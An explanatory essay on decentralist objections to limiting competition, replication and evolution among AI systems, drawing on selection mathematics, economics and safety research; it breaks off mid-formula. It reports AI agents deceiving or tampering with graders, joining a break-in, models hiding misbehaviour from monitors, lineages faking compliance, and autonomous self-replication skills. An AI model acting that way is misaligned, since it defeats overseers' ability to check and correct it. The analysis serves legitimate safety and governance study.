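# Decentralist objections to suppressing competition and evolution among AI systems

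## What limiting AI competition means, and who objects

Some researchers expect that AI systems which copy themselves, vary and compete will drift away from what people care about, because the systems that spread fastest may not be the ones people want. They favour coordinated limits, which are rules that many actors agree on and enforce to restrict how AI systems replicate, vary or compete. Decentralists object to the limits, or to the authority needed to enforce them. Most of the arguments in this dispute come from evolutionary biology, economics and liberal political philosophy, and some are decades older than today's AI systems.

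*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Assadi for the Center for the Governance of AI, describes the outcome that advocates of limits fear, an "evolutionary future" in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming, which nobody chose. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that such competition permanently deprives humanity of much of what it could have had. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad, and decentralists give very different answers.

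### When selection applies

Selection is the process by which variants that are copied more often, by themselves or by others, come to make up more of a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the usual conditions for it in 1970, and Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* restates them for AI. The conditions, which don't mention genes or living things, are that individuals in the population differ (variation), that the differences affect how often they survive and reproduce, and that parents and offspring are correlated in what each contributes to later generations (inheritance).

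If a variant makes up a share p of a population and grows by a factor a in each period, while everything else grows by a factor b, its share in the next period is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). For example, if two variants start at equal size and one grows by 20 percent a month while the other grows by 10 percent, the faster one makes up about 89 percent of the population after two years, even though it has not attacked the slower one and both have kept growing.

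*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model released by IBM. Developers made eighteen models directly from it, of which five were fine-tunes, versions with further training for some purpose, and thirteen were quantizations, compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, and one had many more than the other. The whole family came to 147 models over five generations. A company might try several of the fine-tunes on customer service, deploy thousands of copies of the one that draws the fewest complaints, and have its engineers build the next version from it. The variants would then differ, the most successful one would leave the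 most copies, and the next version would inherit from it.

Laufer and colleagues found that, across the repository, models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. They also found drift over the generations towards permissive licences, English-only use and shorter documentation. They mainly compared the metadata that developers attach to models, and used the text of the documentation as a check, so their findings are weaker evidence about how the models behave. Two fine-tunes of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which is odd for asexual reproduction. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to fast, directed change, because developers alter models on purpose and often in the same direction.

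*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution, which in AI is selection among existing variants, from a Lamarckian kind in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich go further, arguing that Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are a minimum and that a population can meet them while being only marginally Darwinian. AI developers borrow freely across lineages, replace whole designs at once and foresee some of the effects of their changes. Knowing that AI models meet the three conditions is therefore little help in predicting which traits will spread.

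### Three processes that share a name

Writers on this subject use "competition" to mean firms competing to sell models, people choosing which models to copy, or AI systems replicating on their own.

When firms compete, businesses grow or shrink. A firm can win with a model that draws little on its previous one, or with methods it took from a rival, so market success passes traits on only loosely. Societies also set up much of this competition deliberately. Assadi's definition covers only competition that arises from uncoordinated actions and serves no one's purpose, so businesses may still compete for customers, and politicians for votes, within a future that people have chosen.

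People also choose which models to run, fine-tune and build upon, much as breeders choose which animals to breed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that, at least initially, humans will decide which systems receive computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish machines, because breeders can select for docility. In a paper of April 2026, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and control weakens. They see risk in breeder scenarios too, because AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make systems harder to control,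 whereas the traits farmers selected for in cattle did not. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

The remaining case is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes and runs working copies of itself without a person directing it. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it could gravely endanger human societies if the systems were superintelligent. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". One escaped copy is not enough for selection, which requires copies to vary, pass on their differences and spread at different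 rates.

People tend to switch between these cases when they argue. A defence of markets supports competition between companies but has little bearing on software that spreads without customers. Evidence that feral systems would be dangerous does not by itself show that anyone should stop two companies from undercutting each other.

### What each limit would restrict

The proposals differ just as much in what they would restrict. A replication ban could prohibit only autonomous copying, leaving human users free to copy what they like. Müller and colleagues want broader restrictions. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they hold that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". In their paper, they propose to gate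 replication and to treat model variants as genetic material. Taken literally, their proposal would cover all 146 models descended from Granite.

A compute cap limits how much computing power anyone may use. A pause on frontier training temporarily stops work on models more capable than the best existing ones. A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Such a body could impose rules like these.

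| Limit | Firms selling models | People choosing what to copy | AI systems replicating on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous replication | Little effect | Little effect | Forbidden |
| Central control of all replication | Firms need permission to deploy | Users need permission to copy or fine-tune | Forbidden |
| Compute cap | Smaller training runs; fewer running copies if the cap covers use | Slower, but small models still spread | Fewer copies, only if the cap covers use and reaches stolen hardware |
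| Pause on frontier training | Stops the race to the next model; sales continue | Existing models still spread | No direct effect |
| Singleton | As it decides | As it decides | As it decides, if its control holds |

A pause is a poor way to limit selection among existing models, whatever its other merits, and a narrow replication ban is a poor way to limit commercial pressure. Someone could support either policy and still reject central control of all copying.

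Assadi asks the more general question of what could stop an evolutionary future at all, and finds three candidates: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its competitors and survive. If one assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

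With illustrative probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the lower bound is about 39 percent. It falls below 5 percent only if a person is very confident that at least one of the three will arrive. Defence is the candidate that interests decentralists, because it is the only one that requires no common authority or agreement.

### The objections, and who makes them

One objection is that limits are unachievable, because nobody can stop every firm, state and hobbyist from copying software. Another is that the power needed to enforce them would be more dangerous than the competition it suppressed. The third is that limits would violate liberal and pluralist values even if they worked and decent people kept control of them.

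The first two objections seem to conflict, since it is hard to see how enforcing the limits could produce a tyranny if no authority could enforce them. A decentralist can answer that a state may be strong enough to oppress most people but still unable to stop every illicit copy. Müller and colleagues unintentionally lend this answer some support when they warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape it. They conclude that control must be perfect, but a decentralist who thinks perfect control is impossible can accept the same premise and conclude that nobody should attempt it.

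A further claim, separate from all three, is that the successors produced by free evolution would be good in themselves, so their taking over from humanity need not be a loss. This is a claim about value, and someone can raise every objection to limits and still find it repellent.

The economist Robin Hanson is the closest the decentralist side has to a founder. He is best known for describing an economy of ems, software reproductions of particular human minds, in which competition shapes how they live. He accepts that selection is powerful. Assadi traces to Hanson's 1998 work the scenario in which space colonists who spend all their resources on spreading outcompete those who spend any on other things. But Hanson also worries that a world government would decay without competitors. Not all economists agree with him. Bryan Caplan, who has warned that a global totalitarian state could be unusually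 stable, published a critique of Hanson's book on ems.

Liberals in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek value competition as a way to discover what people do not yet know. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* draws on his argument that competition would be wasteful if everyone already knew the relevant facts. The essay defends decentralized AI in general and does not discuss replication. It also endorses simple general rules such as property and contract, and a rule against self-replicating software might count as one. Its concern for human self-direction would conflict with a future in which humans no longer direct anything.

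Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want technological and market selection to run as fast as possible. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes instead d/acc, a programme to speed up defensive and decentralizing technologies ahead of others, which already implies that some technologies should come later. Developers of open-weight models, who publish trained parameters for anyone to run and alter, have a more practical stake. A ban on autonomous replication might affect them little, but control over all copying would end the open publication they depend on.

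In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht contrasts another, looser group of policy writers with the older programme of controlling and aligning a few central systems. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want AI that augments human work. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning want measures that prepare for AI's economic effects, and Séb Krier, Justin Bullock and Sam Hammond want to update institutions so that citizens keep their say. Leicht is sympathetic but points out that competition favours workflows with no humans in them. In chess, the period when a human with a computer could beat a computer alone was short. If he is right, these writers have to restrain the competitive pressure that e/acc celebrates.

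### From uploads to evolvable AI

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The modern argument begins with Hanson's 1994 article *If Uploads Come First*. He reasoned that if people could copy minds as software, wages would fall towards the cost of running another copy. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom warned that unguided evolution might eliminate the things that make life worth living, and considered a singleton as the remedy. He published a paper on the term in 2006. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* followed in 2016.

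The argument moved into public politics in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the same month, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. e/acc gathered a following online that year, and Buterin set out d/acc in November. Boudry and Friederich published their reply to Hendrycks in 2025.

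The paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reopened the question in April 2026. Boudry answered them in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in a letter to the journal that had published them. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but denied that it was close, arguing that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In their reply of 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that lack of certainty is no reason to wait when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. Eight days later, Rana and Singh wrote in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem is useful in theory, but that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to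 justify controls.

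## How competition could erode human values

The case for limiting competition among AI systems rests on the claim that competition can eliminate things people value, even if no one attacks them, because keeping them slows growth. Bostrom made this claim in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he imagined that people could run, copy and edit minds as software. In one of his scenarios, minds that spend time on play, art or friendship earn less and leave fewer copies than minds that only work. This scenario overlaps with Hanson's forecast of subsistence wages. In the other, minds hand over one mental function after another to cheaper standard modules, until the world is full of productive systems that aren't conscious. Humour, dancing and conversation may have helped our ancestors survive and find mates, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would remain useful in this way. He thought that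 under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits evolution favours.

Hendrycks applied the argument to AI in 2023. He expected competitive pressure to lead firms and armies to hand more decisions to AI systems and check fewer of them. If one company tells its system not to get caught breaking the law and a rival tells its system never to break it, the first system has more options and will tend to do better. Hendrycks argued that after many rounds of copying, the most widespread systems would be good at deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding shutdown. He called such systems selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, which a parasite can do without intent. He also doubted that the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would protect people. Reciprocity works only between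 partners who each have something to offer, and kin selection works only between relatives. People would have nothing to offer systems far more capable than themselves and would not be related to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system is selfish. It argues that states, companies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Institutions that keep people in these roles fall behind those that replace them with machines. A government that raises its revenue from automated firms and polices its streets with machines then loses much less by ignoring its citizens.

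The three works differ in what they think will be lost, but they share an argument with four premises:

1. AI lineages differ in ways that they pass on, and some spread faster than others.
2. Some of what people value slows the growth of a lineage that keeps it.
3. Nothing outside the competition, such as a law or a loyal customer, makes up for the lost growth.
4. The cost lasts for many generations.

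If all four premises hold, lineages that keep the value end up with a negligible share of the population. Whether the values that replace it would be worse is a separate question. Few decentralists need to deny the first premise, since AI models already vary, pass on their traits and spread unevenly. They have better grounds for disputing whether keeping the value is a competitive disadvantage, whether anything offsets that disadvantage, and how long it lasts.

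### How a small cost compounds

Suppose holding a value makes a lineage's growth rate lower than its rivals' by s per generation. Over n generations, the ratio of its size to theirs is then multiplied by e^(−sn). A lineage that starts with 99 percent of the population, a ratio of 99 to 1, falls to half of the population after ln(99)/s generations, or about 4.6/s. If s is 1 percent, that takes about 460 generations, and falling from half to 1 percent takes another 460.

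| Growth disadvantage per generation | Generations for a 99% majority to fall to half | At one generation a week | At one every three months | At one every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,595 | 88 years | 1,150 years | 115,000 years |
| 1% | 460 | 9 years | 115 years | 11,500 years |
| 5% | 92 | under 2 years | 23 years | 2,300 years |

At the human pace, a 1 percent disadvantage takes longer than all of recorded history to matter, and other things will have changed by then. It would be urgent if AI lineages turned over every week, but nobody has shown that they do. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and put it at three months to a year. At that pace, a 1 percent disadvantage needs one to five centuries to halve the majority, which leaves people a good deal of time to notice and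 respond. Software that copied and altered itself without waiting for a developer could turn over much faster.

This trend might be hard to notice, however. Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, prove a version of the same result for lineages whose growth depends partly on luck. The logarithm of the ratio between two lineages' sizes has a trend per generation equal to the difference in their average log growth, while random fluctuations around that trend grow only with the square root of the number of generations. If luck typically shifts the ratio by 10 percent in a generation and s is 1 percent, luck and selection have had about equally large effects after 100 generations. After 460, the effect of selection is a little more than twice as large. Someone watching market shares for the first few dozen generations would probably see no trend.

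A lineage whose share is falling also loses in absolute terms when it must compete for scarce resources, such as energy or land, or when the majority can decide what happens to everyone else.

### Whether buyers will breed docile machines

Boudry and Friederich argue that people can breed AI systems for docility, which challenges the premise that nothing offsets the competitive disadvantage of good behaviour. If they are right, the evolution of AI resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Dogs that bite their owners are less likely to be bred. Similarly, an AI system that deceives its customers or resists shutdown should lose customers, and it might lose them faster in a more competitive market. If customers prefer docile systems, then s is negative and the docile lineages take over.

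Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a further reason to expect docility from present models. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and evolution has given them internal substitutes for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it is killed. Heylighen argues that language models have no such history. They produce text for other people and get their goals from users' requests, so they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources. This reason would not apply to an autonomous replicator. A system that had to pay for its own servers and repair its own faults would be maintaining itself, and those that did it badly would disappear, which is how animals came to have values on Heylighen's account.

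Even today's models may cause trouble without any drive to survive, because a goal that comes from their task is apparently enough. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into figuring out, deceiving or interfering with the grading system. About 700 agents also joined a break-in to Hugging Face's live systems.

The domestication objection also assumes that buyers reward the traits they would want on reflection. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested something close to this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), whose title uses a common nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They took two small language models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, and had them write sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters and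 readers, and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the writers on the versions that won. In a second method they also trained them on the reasons that the audience gave. Finally they checked whether the trained models misled people more often than before. The headline results were:

| Task | What the model gained | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
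| Winning elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting engagement | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models behaved this way even though they were instructed to stay truthful. They were not trying to escape or reproduce, and they were docile in that they did what won approval. The results therefore count against the idea that selection by an audience favors honesty. They are weaker evidence about how real markets would behave. The audiences were simulated, and the increases are relative, so the near-tripling of disinformation may have started from a low base. More importantly, no customer in the experiment could return a product, leave a bad review or sue.

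### When competition produces cooperation

Defenders of markets rely on these missing remedies. They expect users to abandon systems that cheat, regulators to reject them and better-behaved rivals to replace them, so that nobody has to design cooperation in. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) agrees that selection can produce cooperation, but argues that AI deployment lacks the necessary conditions. For cooperation to evolve, partners must meet repeatedly and be able to recognize each other, build reputations and punish cheats, and selection must have time to work before the damage accumulates. Markets need low transaction costs, clear rights and side effects small enough to manage. But AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or deploy them through shell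 companies that hide who is accountable.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings so that their own users always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the false demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't eat out, even though every system has done its job perfectly. Breeding for obedience wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from what the owners ask for.

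Trivedi and colleagues' experimental evidence is mostly about prices. Agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to, and in another study they divided markets among themselves. This is poor evidence that competition fails to produce cooperation, since the agents cooperated with each other at customers' expense. It does support a narrower claim that matters more for value erosion, which is that AI systems can learn through competition to cooperate with one another and leave people out. Trivedi and colleagues also discuss a study in which competition between groups of language-model agents did produce cooperation. They point out that the agents were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with known partners and fixed rules, so the classical conditions for cooperation held from the start.

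A decentralist could accept this and reply that people can create the missing conditions. Identity checks for AI agents, liability for their owners and shared records of bad behaviour would make a market more like the repeated game and less like the experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*. Trivedi and colleagues favour building institutions for many interacting systems, and they warn that a single aligned system would be a single point of failure. Their argument is a case against leaving competition unmanaged, which is a weaker conclusion than many advocates of limits want.

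### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao's model allows a more exact answer to whether human choices can make up for the disadvantage of behaving well. Each AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, and instances in the same lineage inherit the same policy, which is a probability of acting in an aligned way. An aligned instance provides a service to people and gives up a fraction c of the resources it would otherwise spend on replication, while a self-directed instance spends everything on replication. The model doesn't assume that any system thinks about human welfare or plans its own survival.

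In each generation, a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once with probability p. It might be a fault in the parameters they share or a failure of the energy supply. The instances then need someone to restore them. People restore aligned instances with probability q and self-directed ones with probability 1 − q, so q measures how accurately people direct their help. A lineage may also have some capacity to restore itself, and R is the ratio of this capacity to people's capacity to restore it.

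Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one disastrous generation can undo a long run of good ones. Alignment can therefore pay in the way that insurance does. It costs a little in ordinary generations and brings help after a shock. If people offer help only after shocks and no rewards in ordinary times, selection favours an aligned share of

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + R)/(2q − 1),

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage can get without paying for it, either because people help self-directed instances by mistake or because the lineage can restore itself.

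Suppose that shocks come in 2 percent of generations and alignment uses 10 percent of an instance's resources. If people never make mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours alignment in 20 percent of actions. That share falls to about 15 percent if people are right 95 percent of the time, and to about 4 percent if the lineage also has a tenth of the human capacity for restoration. Alignment disappears entirely once the lineage has about a fifth of the human capacity, however accurate people are. It also disappears if people are right less than about 86 percent of the time, even if the lineage can't restore itself.

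Rewards in ordinary times do much better. Selection favours full alignment when (2q − 1)B is at least c, where q is accuracy, c is the cost, and B is the reward as a fraction of what an instance normally earns for replication. With accuracy of 90 percent and a cost of 10 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. This is a mathematical version of the domestication objection, which succeeds under these conditions.

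Selection favours alignment only when people reward the particular lineages that help them. If people aid all AI systems alike, selection does not favour alignment, even if help from some systems makes humanity richer and better able to support AI. Self-directed lineages share in those benefits without helping to produce them. Lo and Zhao argue that machines' dependence on people is not enough on its own to make them treat people kindly, contrary to what Samuel Butler supposed in 1863.

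Lo and Zhao also describe how the favourable conditions can erode. A lineage may put resources into restoring itself, and once protecting itself this way takes fewer resources than helping people, selection abruptly switches from favouring help to favouring self-restoration. A growing AI population may also spread a fixed amount of human help so thinly that it is no longer worth earning. On the human side, checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and people who don't bother still enjoy most of the benefits. This free-rider problem is real, but the model treats careful checking as an inherited trait, so that careless people outbreed careful ones. This is the least convincing part of the model, because people can pass a law or set up an inspectorate within a few years, long before any selection among humans could matter.

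Partial alignment may also not be enough. In the model, AI's self-directed activity harms people, and the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to them, so the human population eventually shrinks if the aligned share is below a minimum. In one set of simulations, aligned AI helped the human population grow, which gave people more capacity to restore AI systems and so raised the aligned share. But the AI population also grew, which increased the damage. Restoration outpaced the damage within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks, all from the same starting point, so early luck can decide the outcome in the model. The percentage is not a forecast, because Lo and Zhao say that the model's main quantities are hard to estimate and that its thresholds are theoretical conditions.

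### Penalties, and what happens when they end

People can also punish AI systems that misbehave, by refusing to deploy them or denying them computing power. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on the replication of any instance that people judge to be self-directed. These judgements are sometimes wrong. Lineages can respond in four ways: they can stay self-directed and take the penalty, comply at cost c, appear aligned while remaining self-directed, or replicate outside the channels that people control. The last two also have costs.

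In a worked example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent, and people misjudge 10 percent of cases. Genuinely compliant lineages grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an offender's offspring. Below that range, systems grow faster if they stay self-directed and take the penalty. Above it, lineages that fake compliance grow fastest, because honest systems suffer the harsh penalty whenever people misjudge them, while fakers avoid it entirely.

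Strict control would be safer if people judged compliance more accurately, since the upper limit on penalties exists only because they sometimes punish compliant systems. It would also be safer if faking compliance stayed harder than complying. If faking ever becomes easier, no penalty can make genuine compliance win. Lo and Zhao point to a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Müller and colleagues raise the same weakness when they worry that outward tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. The domestication objection therefore depends on a system that seems tame being tame, which breeders could mostly take for granted with animals.

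Lo and Zhao then suppose that control works, produces a well-aligned population and later ends. They call the end of control decoupling, which could happen if AI systems begin to replicate without human permission. Control determines only the starting mix of lineages, which then moves towards whatever share of aligned behaviour the remaining human rewards support. If those rewards support none, the least aligned type still present takes over.

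Selection could erode alignment within a few human generations. Suppose people no longer distinguish between aligned and self-directed systems, alignment lowers a lineage's reproductive rate by 5 percent per AI generation, shocks are rare, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one. After one human generation, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a fully self-directed one would fall to 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, of what it was. If aligned systems started as 99 percent of the population, they would fall to half in about 90 AI generations, which is less than two human ones.

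Erosion is much slower where people still direct some of their help well. In three simulated cases of this kind, the average aligned share was still at least 87 percent during the first human generation after control ended, but it was falling towards 48, 38 and 20 percent. The median time to get close to those levels ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. An aligned share of 20 percent was too low for the human population to survive. People who lifted controls and saw decades of good behaviour could wrongly conclude that the alignment was permanent.

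Both sides can use this result. An advocate of limits will say that people should never allow decoupling, and so should prevent autonomous replication. A decentralist can argue that, because well-aimed rewards gave lasting protection in the model and control did not, people should focus on helping customers tell good systems from bad ones. That approach still works only if AI systems continue to need something that people can withhold.

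### Values that cost nothing to keep

A different reply is that caring about something need not slow a lineage down. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people with similar resources and similarly capable AI can copy whatever strategy a ruthless AI system might use to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain influence in proportion to their resources. Money, computing power and knowledge are useful for almost any long-term aim, so a patient altruist and a patient tyrant should want to accumulate the same things. If those who care about human flourishing start with 99 percent of the resources and play as well as their rivals, they keep 99 percent, which corresponds to s = 0 in the selection arithmetic.

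In *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term effects of AI, responded to Hanson's scenario of space colonists who spend everything on spreading. Shulman argued that colonists who want to create happy lives can do the same, and begin creating those lives once they have settled the available space. They lose whatever they could have enjoyed on the way, but this may be a tiny part of what the settled resources will eventually support.

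A lineage avoids a competitive disadvantage for as long as it postpones spending on the things it values. If it would grow by 10 percent a generation when it reinvests all its income, spending a tenth of that income on those things lowers its growth by about one percentage point. This is the 1 percent disadvantage that reduced a 99 percent majority to half of the population after 460 generations.

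However, a lineage that defers spending will still be at a disadvantage once it starts, unless the competition is over by then or it can hold what it owns without growing. If rivals remain dangerous forever, it has to keep postponing. Shulman's colonists, for example, can relax behind the frontier only if late arrivals can't take their worlds from them. The deferred-spending reply therefore depends on secure property or strong defences. Assadi thought a strong defensive advantage was one of three things that could prevent an evolutionary future.

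The value also has to last until the lineage can act on it. A value that has no effect on behaviour doesn't put a lineage at a disadvantage, but selection doesn't protect it from copying errors either. If one copy in a thousand loses the value in each generation and none regains it, only 63 percent of the lineage still has it after 460 generations, and half have lost it after about 690. Software can copy itself exactly, which supports Christiano and Shulman's argument, but retraining changes the parameters each time, and a competitive lineage would probably have to retrain often. It would then need to test its descendants for a trait that they have no present reason to show.

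Christiano lists ways his own assumption could fail. AI that pursues what people want may be harder to build than AI that pursues something simple, in which case groups that want the first kind would compete with worse tools. People are physically fragile, so an opponent can threaten them in ways they can't match. They also care about staying alive and living decently in the meantime, not only about their influence over the distant future.

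This last exception matters most for the kinds of loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. A lineage can postpone building art galleries or happy worlds, but people also value how things happen along the way. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every important decision works more slowly in every generation, and it gets nothing for promising to put people in charge later. The aligned service in Lo and Zhao's model can't be postponed either, because people need it now for their hospitals and water supply. For these values, s stays above zero unless customers, laws or institutions offset the disadvantage.

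## Whether a ban on AI replication could be enforced

Advocates of limits want to forbid autonomous replication because, as in Lo and Zhao's model, it could erode alignment within a few human generations. Decentralists reply that nobody could enforce the ban. Many people and firms can already run capable AI models, and more can every year. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its trained parameters. A single lineage that escapes control is enough to defeat the ban, because it can go on copying itself. Decentralists therefore expect a ban to fail eventually, however much governments spend on it.

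The argument's strength depends on what the ban forbids. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, but a dozen or so can run a copy of even a very large open model. Someone can therefore believe that governments could limit training but never control copying.

### Who can run a capable model

Epoch AI, a research organization, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

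Cyber skills matter more for replication, because an escaped system may have to break into computers to find somewhere to run. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on these skills in mid-2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Each attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it was compared to.

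Other measurements of the lag vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an overall lag of about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in 2026, and a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in October 2026. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But access can widen even if the lag never shrinks. With a constant lag of six months, anyone who can afford the hardware will be able to do in six months what only the leading laboratories can do now.

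The hardware needed to run small models is cheap. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier, although it warned that developers often tune small models to the benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The largest open models need much more hardware. Kimi K2, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for dangerous capabilities in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would need the memory of thirteen H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of AI hardware, which together cost roughly $400,000 in 2025.

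Few people own that much hardware, but many can rent it or pay someone else to run the model. Liu and colleagues cite data showing that in late 2025, open models handled about a third of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. So the decentralist is right that many actors can run capable models, but copies of the largest models mostly run on machines their users don't own, and a government could require the owners of those machines to check what they host.

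The claim about recall is the best-supported part of the argument. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Safeguards barely impeded AISI's tests of recent open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this did not stop the testers.

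All of this concerns models that developers have already published. The developer of a closed model can still switch it off, unless someone steals the weights or the model copies them elsewhere. A government could forbid the publication of future models that replicate well, and a lag of several months would give it some time to decide. The United States doesn't seem close to doing so. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models did not yet cover open ones.

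### How well AI systems replicate

Wide access to a model matters for autonomous replication only if the model can keep itself running. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, breaks this ability into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, deploying them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines over time. AISI tested seven frontier models on 20 groups of tasks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the groups, or 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. No model could do everything replication requires. The models were good at buying computing power but struggled to set up copies that would last, and they could not get past a simple identity check.

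These tests used simulated services and examined each skill separately, so a model that passed all of them might still fail to replicate in practice. Failing them is stronger evidence than passing, because a model that lacks the component skills probably can't replicate. AISI's later report on frontier trends, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that language models could hack into other computers and replicate onto them without human help.

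The evidence supports the claim that AI replication is becoming technically possible. It doesn't show how long a copy would last in the real world, where administrators delete unfamiliar software and providers close unpaid accounts. Whether a ban could work depends heavily on how long copies would survive under those conditions.

### Whether one escape is enough

Let R be the average number of new copies that an escaped copy makes before someone removes it. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the lineage dies out. If R is above 1, the lineage may still die out by chance while it is small, but it may instead keep growing until it runs short of hardware.

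The odds depend on how much luck varies from copy to copy. Suppose each copy replicates at a steady rate and survives for a fixed time, so that the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution. The probability s that a lineage starting from one copy survives indefinitely then satisfies

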